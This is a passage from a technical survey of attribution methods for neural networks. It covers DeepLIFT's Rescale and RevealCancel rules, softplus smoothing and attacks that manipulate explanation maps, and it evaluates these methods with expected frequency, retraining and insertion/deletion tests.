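Sundararajan and colleagues think it is. A network often has more weights than its function requires, so training can reach the same function with different weights depending on the random starting point. They see no reason for the explanation to differ when the function is the same. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) had already raised this objection against DeepLIFT, LRP, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. The genomics study *Uncovering tissue-specific binding features from differential deep learning* chose integrated gradients over DeepLIFT for this reason.

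*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tested LRP on networks in which some image regions have no connection to the explained output. Inserting a linear layer, arranged so that the contributions from those regions cancelled, left the function unchanged, but LRP's positive-only rule then moved nearly all the relevance to the disconnected regions. Inserting a purely linear layer would not change Rescale's attributions, because its multipliers combine there exactly as the weights do.

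*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu et al., 2022) describes rule-based methods as explaining predictions from a "message-passing point of view", which depends on the network's structure by design. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) also allows for methods that depend on the implementation. On this view, both Rescale maps are correct. In g, the x₁ branch contributes 2 to the outer unit and the x₂ branch subtracts 1. In f, the offset of −1 is applied after the branches combine, so both branches share its effect.

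This defence works for someone who wants to know how signals flow through a particular network and can see its wiring. It is weaker for a heat map of pixels, which does not show the wiring. A viewer who wants to know what the output depends on would get different answers for the same function, depending on how the network is wired.

Pahde and colleagues propose canonization, rewriting a network in a standard form before explaining it, mainly by merging batch normalisation into neighbouring linear layers. They found that it generally helped, though the effect varied with the aspect of explanation quality they measured. Canonization of this kind can't reconcile f with g, because the offset comes before a ReLU in one network and after it in the other.

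### RevealCancel

The Rescale rule also misses some interactions. For example, min(x₁, x₂) equals x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (1, 3), with reference (0, 0), the ReLU outputs zero for both the input and the reference, so its multiplier is 0 and x₁ gets all the credit, as it does under integrated gradients.

Shrikumar and colleagues' second rule, RevealCancel, splits a unit's change in input into the sum of its positive contributions, Δz⁺, and the sum of its negative ones, Δz⁻. It then measures the effect of adding the positive part, both before and after the negative part is in place, and takes the average:

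Δy⁺ = ½ [φ(z₀ + Δz⁺) − φ(z₀)] + ½ [φ(z₀ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − φ(z₀ + Δz⁻)]

The formula for Δy⁻ swaps the signs. The multipliers Δy⁺/Δz⁺ and Δy⁻/Δz⁻ can differ. In the example, Δz⁺ is 1 and Δz⁻ is −3, which gives Δy⁺ = 0.5 and Δy⁻ = −0.5. Each input's contribution is 0.5, the same as under the Shapley–Shubik method.

RevealCancel also gives (1.5, −0.5) for both f and g, but in other cases its attributions still depend on how the network is wired. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) at (2, 1, 4), with a reference of zero, it returns (1, 0.5, −1.5). If a separate linear unit first computes x₁ − x₃, the result is (0.5, 0.5, −1), because x₁ and x₃ now reach the ReLU as one negative contribution instead of a positive and a negative one. Merging linear layers can therefore change the map under RevealCancel, which it cannot do under Rescale.

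### Why the later layers still matter

DeepLIFT escapes the convergence that Sixt and colleagues found in most modified backward rules, and the reason lies in its linear layers. For a lower unit whose Δ is positive, the backward step is

r⁺(lower) = (W⁺)ᵀ r⁺(upper) + (W⁻)ᵀ r⁻(upper)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the multipliers for positive and negative changes, and W⁺ and W⁻ hold the positive and negative weights. A negative weight turns an increase below into a decrease above, so the lower unit's positive multiplier has to draw on the upper unit's negative one. Positive and negative signals therefore mix at every layer, and the negative entries of W⁻ stop the vectors from collapsing onto one direction.

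Sixt and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the mixing, so that the positive chain used only W⁺ and the negative chain only W⁻. In this ablated version, the positive chain is a product of non-negative matrices. The matrices in the negative chain have no positive entries, so multiplying them in pairs also gives non-negative matrices. The ablated method converged and, along with positive-only LRP, was among the fastest to do so. On ResNet-50, numerical instability made the measurement unreliable in the earliest layers.

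Under Rescale, r⁺ and r⁻ are equal, so the step multiplies by the full signed weight matrix, as in the raw gradient. With a zero reference, Rescale therefore gives clearly different maps for the two classes of the earlier two-unit network, whereas the maps from positive-only LRP differed only in sign.

### Digits and DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues first tested DeepLIFT on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a convolutional network that reached 99.2 per cent accuracy. They tried to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3, by erasing pixels. They ranked the pixels by how much more each one supported the original class than the target class, erased up to 157 of the highest-ranked (20 per cent of the image), and measured how far the log-odds moved towards the target. Over 1,000 images, RevealCancel did best, and replacing it with Rescale in some layers made the results worse.

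Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that saturation is rare on these digits. If so, RevealCancel's lead must come mostly from how it handles positive and negative contributions. The test erases pixels by setting them to zero. This suits DeepLIFT, which uses zero as its reference here, but integrated gradients used the same reference.

The DNA experiment used simulated sequences of 200 letters, with short patterns (motifs) that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. A quarter of the sequences contained both kinds of motif, a quarter only GATA1 motifs, a quarter only TAL1 motifs and a quarter neither. One network learned three tasks: detecting GATA1, TAL1, and both together. Because the researchers had inserted the motifs, they knew which parts of a sequence should matter for each task.

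Guided backpropagation, multiplied by the input's difference from the reference, wrongly gave TAL1 motifs positive scores on the GATA1 task. On the task that required both motifs, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less, but RevealCancel never did.

However, RevealCancel was noisier when used in every layer. As the min example shows, it can assign credit through a unit that outputs zero in both runs, and in the early layers such a unit may have received only noise. For DNA, Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer worked best, while for the digits it was best to use RevealCancel throughout. Users therefore have to choose the rules for each network, as with LRP.

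### Sensitivity to the reference

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) calls the reference DeepLIFT's only crucial setting apart from the rule. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing the reference by asking what one wants to measure differences against, and sometimes averaging over several references. In genomics, *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* uses 20 shuffled copies of each sequence, which break up the motifs but preserve the frequencies of pairs of neighbouring letters. *Regression convolutional neural network models implicate peripheral immune regulatory variants* instead uses all zeros, which represents a sequence of unknown letters.

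*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) adapts DeepLIFT to VMamba, an image classifier that scans patches in four directions and carries an internal state from one patch to the next. Such networks multiply signals together, which DeepLIFT's original rules can't handle. For ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) at (3, 1), the version of Rescale that Ancona and colleagues analysed credits each input with 2, for a total of 4, although the output is only 2. *MambaLIFT* splits the joint effect of two factors equally, so each input gets 1.

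On 1,000 ImageNet images, replacing a mean-colour reference with a black one hardly changed the logit difference to be explained (8.94 and 8.93), but the rank correlation between the two sets of maps was only 0.11. Maps averaged over four noise references agreed better with the mean-colour maps (0.39) than maps made with a single noise reference did (0.26). All these maps satisfied completeness.

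They also tested faithfulness by replacing pixels with the mean colour, in order of importance and in reverse order, and measuring the gap between the two output curves. A larger gap means a more faithful explanation. The table gives results for the smaller VMamba on the images used for tuning. With γ = 0, convolutions keep DeepLIFT's own rule, while γ = 0.15 uses LRP's gamma rule instead.

| Method | Mean-colour reference | Blurred reference | Four noise references |
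|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 2.11 | 2.52 |
| MambaLIFT, γ = 0 | 2.05 | 2.76 | 2.79 |
| MambaLIFT, γ = 0.15 | 3.75 | 3.74 | 4.10 |

With noise references, DeepLIFT's own rules add little to integrated gradients, and most of MambaLIFT's lead comes from the gamma rule. MambaLIFT scored 4.16 on separate test images, and MambaLRP, a version of LRP for the same family of networks, scored 3.88. The difference almost disappeared when Kakati and Puhan replaced pixels with blurred ones instead.

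They also compared the credit MambaLIFT gives to parts of the network with the effect of disabling those parts. With noise references, MambaLIFT attributed 30 per cent of the logit difference to the state's memory of earlier patches. Removing that memory raised the logit by 29 per cent of the same difference, rather than lowering it.

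## Smooth activations: replacing the ReLU

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and LRP's epsilon rule both turn the ReLU's sudden change of slope into a gradual one, but in deep networks they generally leave no surrogate function that anyone could run. A more direct way is to replace the ReLU itself with a smooth function. The usual choice is softplus,

softplus_β(z) = ln(1 + exp(βz)) / β

which has the slope 1/(1 + exp(−βz)). The slope rises from 0 to 1, faster for larger β, and softplus approaches the ReLU as β grows.

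| Activation | Value at z = 0 | Slope at −1 | Slope at −0.1 | Slope at 0.1 | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Softplus, β = 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

A ReLU unit with an input of 0.1 passes on the whole gradient. A softplus unit with β = 0.9 passes on 52 per cent of it, only slightly more than the 48 per cent it would pass on with an input of −0.1.

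Researchers use softplus in two ways. Some train a network with ReLUs and swap in softplus only to compute the explanation. The weights stay the same, and the altered network is an explicit surrogate that one can run to test how well it classifies. Others train the network with softplus from the start. The smooth network itself makes the predictions, so its raw gradient explains them without a surrogate.

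### Curvature and manipulation

The swap began as a defence against tampering. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an imperceptible change to an image can turn its attribution map into almost any chosen picture while the network's output stays nearly the same. They search for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

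where h is the attribution map, t the target map, f the list of outputs for all classes, and γ a number that balances the two aims. The search needs the derivative of the map. For the raw gradient this is the network's second derivative, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. The attack therefore relies on softplus too. For most methods the researchers raised β from 10 to 100 during the search, and they then tested the finished image on the original ReLU network.

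They attacked 100 random ImageNet images on VGG-16 for each of six explanation methods, including the raw gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP. The resulting attribution maps were close to their targets, and the predicted class of every image stayed the same. In one example, a photograph of a dog produced the attribution map of a cat.

Their explanation is geometric. All the images that give a class the same score form a surface, like a contour line on a hillside but in many dimensions, and the gradient is always at right angles to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way without changing the score. For two nearby images p and q on the surface of a softplus network, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

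‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ βC d(p, q)

Here n is the gradient rescaled to length 1, and d is the distance along the surface. The constant C depends on the weights and on how short the gradient can become. In a ReLU network the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite.

The function f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + x₂ has one such kink, at x₁ = 0. When x₁ moves from −0.01 to 0.01, and x₂ falls just enough to keep the output constant, the gradient turns by 45 degrees, from (0, 1) to (1, 1). With softplus in place of the ReLU, the same step turns the gradient by 2.3 degrees at β = 10 and by 0.2 degrees at β = 0.9.

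In the experiments, lowering β brought the maps of manipulated images back towards the originals, and a value around 1 worked well. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly, but such attacks matched their targets much less closely. SmoothGrad protected the maps about as well but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one.

### One unit, and many layers

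Replacing the activation changes the network's structure, while SmoothGrad perturbs the input, but for a single ReLU unit the two can be equivalent. As the section on SmoothGrad showed, averaging over noise in the unit's input z turns the jump in slope into a gradual rise. The average slope is the probability that the noisy input is positive. If the noise follows a logistic distribution with scale 1/β, which looks like a normal distribution with heavier tails, this probability is exactly 1/(1 + exp(−βz)), the slope of softplus. Softplus is therefore a ReLU averaged over logistic noise. Normal noise with a standard deviation of about 1.74/β has nearly the same effect. This standard deviation is 0.17 at β = 10 and 1.9 at β = 0.9.

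Dombrowski and colleagues state that, for f(x) = ReLU(w·x), averaging the gradient over noisy inputs gives the gradient of softplus with β/‖w‖ in place of β. The division by ‖w‖ is needed because larger weights amplify the noise. In their proof, they add separate logistic noise to each pixel and treat the combined noise along w as logistic too. This is exact for one pixel, but the sum over many pixels is closer to a normal distribution. The mistake matters little in practice, since the slopes under the two distributions differ by at most about 0.02.

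Even with one hidden layer of several units, SmoothGrad gives unit i noise of strength σ‖wᵢ‖, whereas the swap gives every unit the same β. To reproduce SmoothGrad's map up to that small error, each unit would need its own value, βᵢ = 1.74/(σ‖wᵢ‖).

In deeper networks the two methods can give different answers for the same function. Applying a ReLU several times in a row has the same effect as applying it once. SmoothGrad depends only on the function, so at x = 0 it returns 0.5 however many ReLUs there are. But softplus applied n times is

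ln(n + exp(βx)) / β

and its slope at x = 0 is 1/(n + 1). That is 1/2 for one layer, 1/3 for two and 1/11 for ten. The swap therefore violates implementation invariance, as Grad-CAM and AttnLRP do. Dombrowski and colleagues emphasise that their theorem covers one layer only. For deeper networks they rely on the observation that both methods give similar-looking maps with much less noise than the raw gradient.

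### Whether the surrogate still describes the network

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), one referee asked why a map computed with different activations should still count as an explanation of the original network. The referee suggested comparing the smoothed and original maps on unmanipulated images and running pixel-removal tests.

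The concern is reasonable, because the swap changes the network's values as well as its slopes. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues point out in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) that n softplus functions in a row turn an input of 0 into ln(n + 1)/β, where ReLUs would return 0. With 16 layers and β = 0.9, this is 3.1. Real networks have weights between the activations, so the drift will differ, but the later layers still receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. Their remedy, centred softplus, subtracts ln(2)/β so that an input of 0 gives an output of 0.

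How large β must be for softplus maps to resemble ReLU maps seems to depend on the network. In their attacks, Dombrowski and colleagues could start at β = 10 on VGG-16 but had to start at 30 on the much deeper DenseNet-121. For defence, they recommend a β of around 1, far below both. They also observed that at small β the gradient maps become more like those of guided backpropagation and LRP. This is not clearly an improvement, since those maps can depend very little on the class.

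As β approaches zero in a network of linear layers and softplus units, each unit's slope approaches a constant that depends only on the weights, so the explanation map for a given class approaches the same map for every image. The same happens with centred softplus, because the network becomes linear. No attack could alter such a map, but it would contain no information about any particular prediction.

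Recovering the original explanation map from a manipulated image is evidence of stability, but only indirect evidence of faithfulness. Anyone who replaces the ReLU with a smooth activation can at least check whether the surrogate still makes the network's predictions on ordinary test images.

### Training with softplus from the start

The referee in the NeurIPS reviews also asked about training with softplus, and warned that a small β might not make the trained network less curved. Training can in fact undo the smoothing, because

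softplus_0.9(10z) / 10 = softplus_9(z)

A network's sharpness depends on both β and the size of its weights. If the weights before a unit grow tenfold and those after it shrink tenfold, a network with β = 0.9 becomes as sharp as one with β = 9 and the original weights.

In a follow-up study, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the strength of weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), a penalty on the second derivatives of the output, and β. The weights stayed about the same size across values of β, so training did not cancel the smoothing. Lower values of β made the maps more stable. Accuracy held up at β = 5 and 10 but fell slightly when β was below 5.

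The three measures worked best together. The table gives the correlation between the map of an image and the map of a noisy copy, averaged over the test set. The noise had a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent of the pixel range.

| Network | Raw gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no extra measures | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
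| Softplus (β = 10), weight decay and curvature penalty | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Since the second network differs from the first in three ways, the table does not show how much softplus contributed. The perturbations were also random, and a deliberate attack would be harder to withstand.

In their study of the trade-off between complexity and faithfulness, Mehrpanah and colleagues isolated the effect of the activation by training convolutional networks that differed only in β, and measured how grainy the map itself was. The networks had no skip connections or batch normalisation. They were trained on Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing), CIFAR-10, and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet) at two image sizes, with ten random seeds for each dataset.

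On all of them, the expected frequency (average spatial frequency) of the raw gradient map rose with β on average. It varied noticeably between seeds, which they attribute to the random initial weights. On Imagenette, it was 0.390 × 10⁻⁴ for a ReLU network and 0.202 × 10⁻⁴ for a softplus network with β = 0.9. The explanation gap is zero for both networks, as it is for any raw gradient.

Training a network with softplus in place of the ReLU is the cleanest way to get a smoother map, but the map is exact only for the softplus network. It does not show what a ReLU network trained on the same photographs relies on, so it does not help someone who has to explain a ReLU network already in use.

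### The price in accuracy

The smoother networks also learned more slowly. To compare networks of similar ability, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training once validation accuracy reached 60 per cent on Imagenette, 70 per cent on CIFAR-10 or 80 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. The drop from 0.390 to 0.202 was measured on mediocre classifiers. A network at 60 per cent may not yet have learned the fine details that a better one would use.

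When they removed the cap on Imagenette and trained for about 200 epochs (passes through the training data), the smoother networks no longer performed as well as the sharper ones, ending with lower validation accuracy. Sharper activations still gave grainier maps, but the pattern was less clear. They regard the lost accuracy as the expected result of restricting a network's ability to learn high-frequency information.

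Some of the loss may simply come from initialisation, since Mehrpanah and colleagues note that standard ways of choosing initial weights suit ReLUs better than their smooth replacements. The upward drift of plain softplus, which gets worse as β falls, may also contribute. Srinivas and colleagues avoid the drift with centred softplus. They train a separate β for each layer, with a penalty on large values, and limit how much the linear and normalisation layers can amplify a signal. They report much lower curvature than in standard networks, with similar accuracy.

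Their measure of curvature divides the size of the second derivative by the length of the gradient, so multiplying the function by ten does not change its value. It does not measure spatial grain, though, so their result does not establish that a fully accurate network can have a map as smooth as the one at β = 0.9.

### Other influences on the grain

Other parts of the network also affect how grainy a map is, sometimes in unexpected ways. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that batch normalisation generally raised the map's high-frequency content considerably, and that skip connections raised it slightly. The second result need not conflict with Balduzzi and colleagues' finding that skip connections slow the shattering of gradients, because shattering concerns how gradients vary across inputs, not across the pixels of one map.

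The scaling identity for softplus plausibly explains the effect of batch normalisation. Batch normalisation divides a signal by its standard deviation. If that is small, the division amplifies the signal and makes the next activation sharper, as larger weights would. Srinivas and colleagues found that when they prevented batch normalisation from amplifying at all, networks tended to diverge or fail to train, so some of this sharpness may be hard to avoid. Replacing the ReLU with softplus with β = 1 lowered the expected frequency with or without these components.

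Transformers fit the theory less well. Myana and colleagues observe that smooth activations are now the norm in new architectures. The vision transformers ViT-Base and DeiT3 use GELU, while EfficientNet uses SiLU, which multiplies z by 1/(1 + exp(−z)). These activations may not make a transformer's maps smoother, however. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the same vision transformer on Imagenette with each activation, the GELU version had an expected frequency of 0.248 and the ReLU version 0.239, although their theory predicts a lower frequency for GELU.

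The difference is small, and they do not report how much it varies between seeds, so it may be due to chance in training. Both values are well below the convolutional ReLU network's 0.390, which suggests that the architecture mattered more than the activation. They suspect that transformers do not fit their mathematical model, which approximates a network by a particular kind of smooth similarity function between images.

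Studies also disagree about the effect of noise during training. Smilkov and colleagues saw cleaner maps after training with noisy images, both for handwritten digits and for Inception on ImageNet. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that Gaussian noise in training had a negligible effect on the map's high frequencies and left the results out of their paper. Smilkov and colleagues judged coherence by eye rather than measuring high frequencies, and a map could become more coherent while its fine grain stayed the same. The two groups also used different networks, and without the omitted results, readers cannot tell whether the noise levels were comparable.

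### Penalising curvature while keeping the ReLU

One can also keep the ReLU and train the network to be less curved. In 2020, Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, proposed adding a penalty on the largest curvature of the training loss with respect to the image. The logits of a ReLU network have no curvature between kinks, but the loss does, because it passes the logits through the softmax. For two classes with logits s₁ and s₂, where p is the probability of the first class, the formula they use reduces to

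p(1 − p) ‖∇s₁ − ∇s₂‖²

The penalty is therefore large where the predicted probability p is near 0.5 and the two logits have very different gradients. If the difference between the gradients has length 2, the penalty is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.04 at p = 0.99.

This formula leaves out the kinks, where the gradient jumps. The penalty probably reduces these jumps indirectly, since a network with smaller gradients also tends to have smaller jumps. Softplus smooths the kinks but does not directly limit the gradient's norm.

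Wang and colleagues tested the penalty by attacking the maps of 500 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-20. On nearly all their measures, the penalty made the raw gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad much harder to manipulate than ordinary training did. It did about as well as adversarial training and sometimes better. Another method, which directly penalises changes in the integrated-gradients map, gave the strongest protection but trained more slowly and lost more accuracy.

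They also tried an attack without retraining. On a standard ResNet-50, they altered ImageNet photographs with the sole aim of changing the raw gradient map, then computed other maps for the same photographs. Summed over several attack strengths, the change in the map's direction was 0.93 for the raw gradient, 0.77 for integrated gradients and 0.47 for SmoothGrad. An attacker can therefore distort an integrated-gradients map considerably by computing only the raw gradient, which takes less compute.

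All these tests measure how much a map changes when the image changes, not how grainy the map is. A linear function f(x) = w·x has no curvature, and its map is w for every image, so no attack can alter the map. But if the entries of w are random, the map still looks like static.

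## How the methods compare on common tests

Mehrpanah and colleagues directly measured the smoothness of attribution maps from seven methods on the same networks. Other researchers have compared many of these methods by altering images or networks and checking whether the maps highlight what mattered.

### Expected frequency

Mehrpanah and colleagues summarise the grain of a map in one number, its expected frequency (EF). The calculation has four steps.

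1. Replace each pixel's attribution with its rank among all the pixels, scaled to run from 0 to 1.
2. Decompose the result into waves across the image. The power of a wave is the square of its height.
3. Average the power over all directions, which gives one value S(ω) for each spatial frequency ω, and rescale these values so that they add up to 1.
4. Take the average frequency, weighted by power:

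EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

If 70 per cent of the power lies at frequency 1, 20 per cent at frequency 2 and 10 per cent at frequency 4, EF is 1.5. Moving another 10 per cent from frequency 1 to frequency 4 raises it to 1.8. The change from the raw gradient is

ΔEF = |EF(raw gradient) − EF(map)|

Mehrpanah and colleagues use ΔEF as a stand-in for the explanation gap.

The table gives Mehrpanah and colleagues' results, averaged over 1,000 images and multiplied by 10,000. The number in brackets is the change from the raw gradient. They report only the size of this change, but the EF values show its direction. They trained the two small convolutional networks (CNNs) on Imagenette, one with ReLUs and the other with softplus at β = 0.9. ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B16 were pretrained on ImageNet.

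| Method | ReLU CNN | Softplus CNN | ResNet-50 | ViT-B16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (−0.104) | 0.196 (−0.005) | 0.247 (−0.017) | 0.221 (−0.001) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 (+0.007) | 0.205 (+0.003) | 0.253 (−0.010) | 0.221 (−0.001) |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 (−0.090) | 0.202 (0.000) | 0.294 (+0.031) | 0.222 (0.000) |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 (+0.005) | 0.204 (+0.002) | 0.254 (−0.009) | 0.224 (+0.003) |
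| Grad-CAM | 0.293 (−0.097) | 0.177 (−0.025) | 0.133 (−0.130) | 0.181 (−0.041) |
| LRP | 0.394 (+0.005) | Undefined | 0.282 (+0.019) | Undefined |

On the ReLU CNN, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation lowered EF by about a quarter. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP raised it slightly, so by this measure they did not smooth. These three methods normally multiply by the image or by its difference from a reference, which can add edges to the map.

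The order is different on ResNet-50, where Grad-CAM halved EF and SmoothGrad lowered it by only 6 per cent. Guided backpropagation, whose maps look clean, raised EF by 12 per cent. (An earlier preprint gives Grad-CAM's EF as 1.133, a misprint for the 0.133 in the conference version.)

The ranking step may explain this last result. A guided map has a nearly blank background, but ranking ignores the size of differences, so background values of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.002 can end up as far apart as values of 10, 30 and 20 on the object. The measure therefore picks up background noise that is too faint for a viewer to see.

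The results also depend on settings that Mehrpanah and colleagues do not report. SmoothGrad's ΔEF is zero without added noise and varies with the noise level σ, and too few samples leave random grain in the map. Grad-CAM's EF depends on the chosen layer and the method used to enlarge the grid. These choices could explain why Grad-CAM was no smoother than SmoothGrad on the ReLU CNN, even though its maps start from a coarser grid. Although the measures are free of hyperparameters, as Mehrpanah and colleagues say, the methods they compare are not.

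The effect of softplus is also less certain than the table suggests. EF falls by 48 per cent between the ReLU and softplus networks in the table, but by at most a third in the paper's plot of the same dataset, which covers ten random seeds. The plot's values are about ten times as large as the table's. Given these differences, it is safer to compare values within one column than across the paper.

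### Which LRP rule?

LRP's small ΔEF means little unless we know which rule produced it, and Mehrpanah and colleagues don't name the rule. They computed their ImageNet results with Captum, a software library for explaining networks. According to Captum's *LRP* documentation, the library applies a preset rule to each type of layer unless the user chooses another.

The results suggest that the LRP test used the epsilon rule with a very small ε, which almost equals gradient times input. LRP and DeepLIFT have the same EF to three decimals on the ReLU CNN, and DeepLIFT with a zero reference also comes close to gradient times input when the network's offsets matter little. The two methods differ on ResNet-50 (0.282 and 0.254), so the choice of rule is only an inference. If it is right, the LRP row does not show how the positive-only rule would perform, since that rule suppresses much more of the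 network's signal.

### Small changes on transformers

On the transformer, only Grad-CAM changed EF appreciably. Mehrpanah and colleagues found much the same when they trained two vision transformers from scratch on Imagenette. SmoothGrad left EF unchanged to three decimal places in both, while Grad-CAM lowered it by 0.034 in the ReLU version and 0.051 in the GELU version.

A ΔEF near zero means only that a map is about as grainy as the raw gradient, which may itself be a poor explanation of a transformer. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2025) argue that transformers are hard to explain with gradients because gradients flow through them unevenly. This imbalance violates a version of completeness that also counts the network's offsets. Convolutional networks satisfy this version naturally. *LibraGrad* corrects the imbalance by pruning and rescaling paths in the backward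 pass, without changing the forward pass. If the correction is needed, a method that stays close to the raw gradient has the same imbalance.

### What ΔEF misses

Mehrpanah and colleagues plot EF against ΔEF and describe a trade-off between complexity and faithfulness. Part of that trade-off holds by definition, because EF and ΔEF add up to the raw gradient's EF for any map smoother than the raw gradient. On the ReLU CNN, the sum is 0.390 for both SmoothGrad (0.286 + 0.104) and Grad-CAM (0.293 + 0.097). Every method that smooths must therefore lie on the same line of fixed slope, though its place on that line is an empirical result.

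A map can also have a ΔEF of zero and be entirely wrong. Suppose the raw gradient on a strip of four pixels is (0, 0, 3, 1) and a method returns (3, 1, 0, 0). The method highlights the wrong pixels, and the squared distance between the maps is 20. But the second map is the first shifted by two pixels, wrapping around at the ends. Such a shift doesn't change the power at any frequency, so EF stays the same. Reversing the sign of every attribution doesn't change EF either.

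EF does not change when a map is shifted or rotated, which Mehrpanah and colleagues list as an advantage. This is useful for measuring grain, since a cat on the left should not count as smoother than a cat on the right, but it is a serious weakness for measuring faithfulness. Even as a measure of grain, EF reduces a whole spectrum to an average, so a map with all its power at frequency 2 has the same EF as one with half at frequency 1 and half at frequency 3.

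The mathematical case for the proxy starts from the assumption that a surrogate changes only the network's high-frequency behaviour, so low frequencies contribute almost nothing to the gap between the two. This is plausible for SmoothGrad with little noise, but hard to justify for Grad-CAM, which replaces everything above the chosen layer with a linear function.

They then model the network's spectrum as 2b/(1 + b²ω²), where a larger b means a smoother network. Between frequencies l and h, the expected frequency is

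∫ ω · 2b/(1 + b²ω²) dω = (1/b) ln[(1 + b²h²)/(1 + b²l²)]

The integral for EF is proportional to b when b is small and to 1/b when b is large, and so is the corresponding integral for the explanation gap. But this calculation uses the unnormalized spectrum, whereas the experiments divide the spectrum by its total. After that division, EF approaches a constant at both extremes, for example (l + h)/2 for small b, and the two measures no longer scale in the same way. Even if they did, two methods with different surrogates might not rank in the same order on both measures.

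ΔEF is thus best read as a measure of how much a method changes the grain of the map. Mehrpanah and colleagues come close to this reading when they say that ΔEF reflects the degree of engineering behind a simpler map. Determining whether the map still shows what the network uses requires a test of the network's behaviour.

### Removing pixels and retraining

If a network fails after the pixels that a map ranks highest are covered, the reason may be that those pixels mattered, or that the covered image is unlike any the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these two explanations in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by training new networks on the covered images.

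Hooker et al. (2019) computed a map for every training and test image, replaced a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered images. A large loss of accuracy means the removed pixels held information that the new network could not get elsewhere. They removed up to 90 per cent of the pixels, using ImageNet and sets of food and bird photographs, and compared the maps with a random ranking and an edge detector.

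New networks trained on ImageNet images with a randomly chosen 90 per cent of the pixels replaced still reached 63.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.7 per cent on the original images. Replacing the pixels ranked highest by the raw gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy no more than replacing random pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than these three methods, despite its extra computation. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly beat the random ranking.

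SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both keep the variance of the gradient across noisy copies, which ordinary SmoothGrad averages away, so they rank a pixel highly if its gradient is strong but changes sign between copies. Covering such a pixel can harm the prediction, so removal tests should favour these two methods. Neither generally has a surrogate function, so their success does not support the case for explaining a smoother network.

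In their spectral analysis, Mehrpanah and colleagues likewise prefer squared gradients and report that their own pixel-removal tests support the choice. They add that the sign of a path-averaged gradient can depend on how much of the path is averaged. For example, if f(x) = x², the input is x = 1 and the reference is −2, the average slope over the fraction σ of the path nearest the input is 2 − 3σ. This average is positive for small σ, zero at σ = 2/3, and negative over the whole path. When it is zero, a ranking would put the feature last.

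Retraining produces a different network from the one the map explains, so the test score depends on the information in the images as much as on the original network's decisions. Suppose every photograph contains two clues to its class and the original network uses only the first. A faithful map marks the first clue. After the first clue is removed, the new network can learn from the second and lose no accuracy, so the faithful map scores no better than a random one.

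The shape of the covered area can also reveal the class. If a map highlights exactly the pixels of a spoon, covering them leaves a spoon-shaped patch of plain colour, and the new network can learn to recognise that shape. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) examined this problem in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They fill each removed pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the shape harder to detect, and they test the original network without retraining it.

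### Insertion and deletion

Training dozens of networks takes a lot of computation, so most comparisons test the original network on altered images. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed the usual pair of scores in *RISE*. For the deletion score, one replaces pixels with a constant colour, most important first, and plots the probability of the explained class as pixels are replaced. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better. For the insertion score, one starts from a blurred copy, restores the original pixels in the same order and measures the area under the new curve, where higher is better.

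If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0 as each quarter of the pixels disappears, the deletion score is 0.25. If it falls more slowly, from 0.8 to 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the score is 0.525. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 0.123 on deletion and 0.677 on insertion. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and uses no gradients, did better on both, with 0.108 and 0.727.

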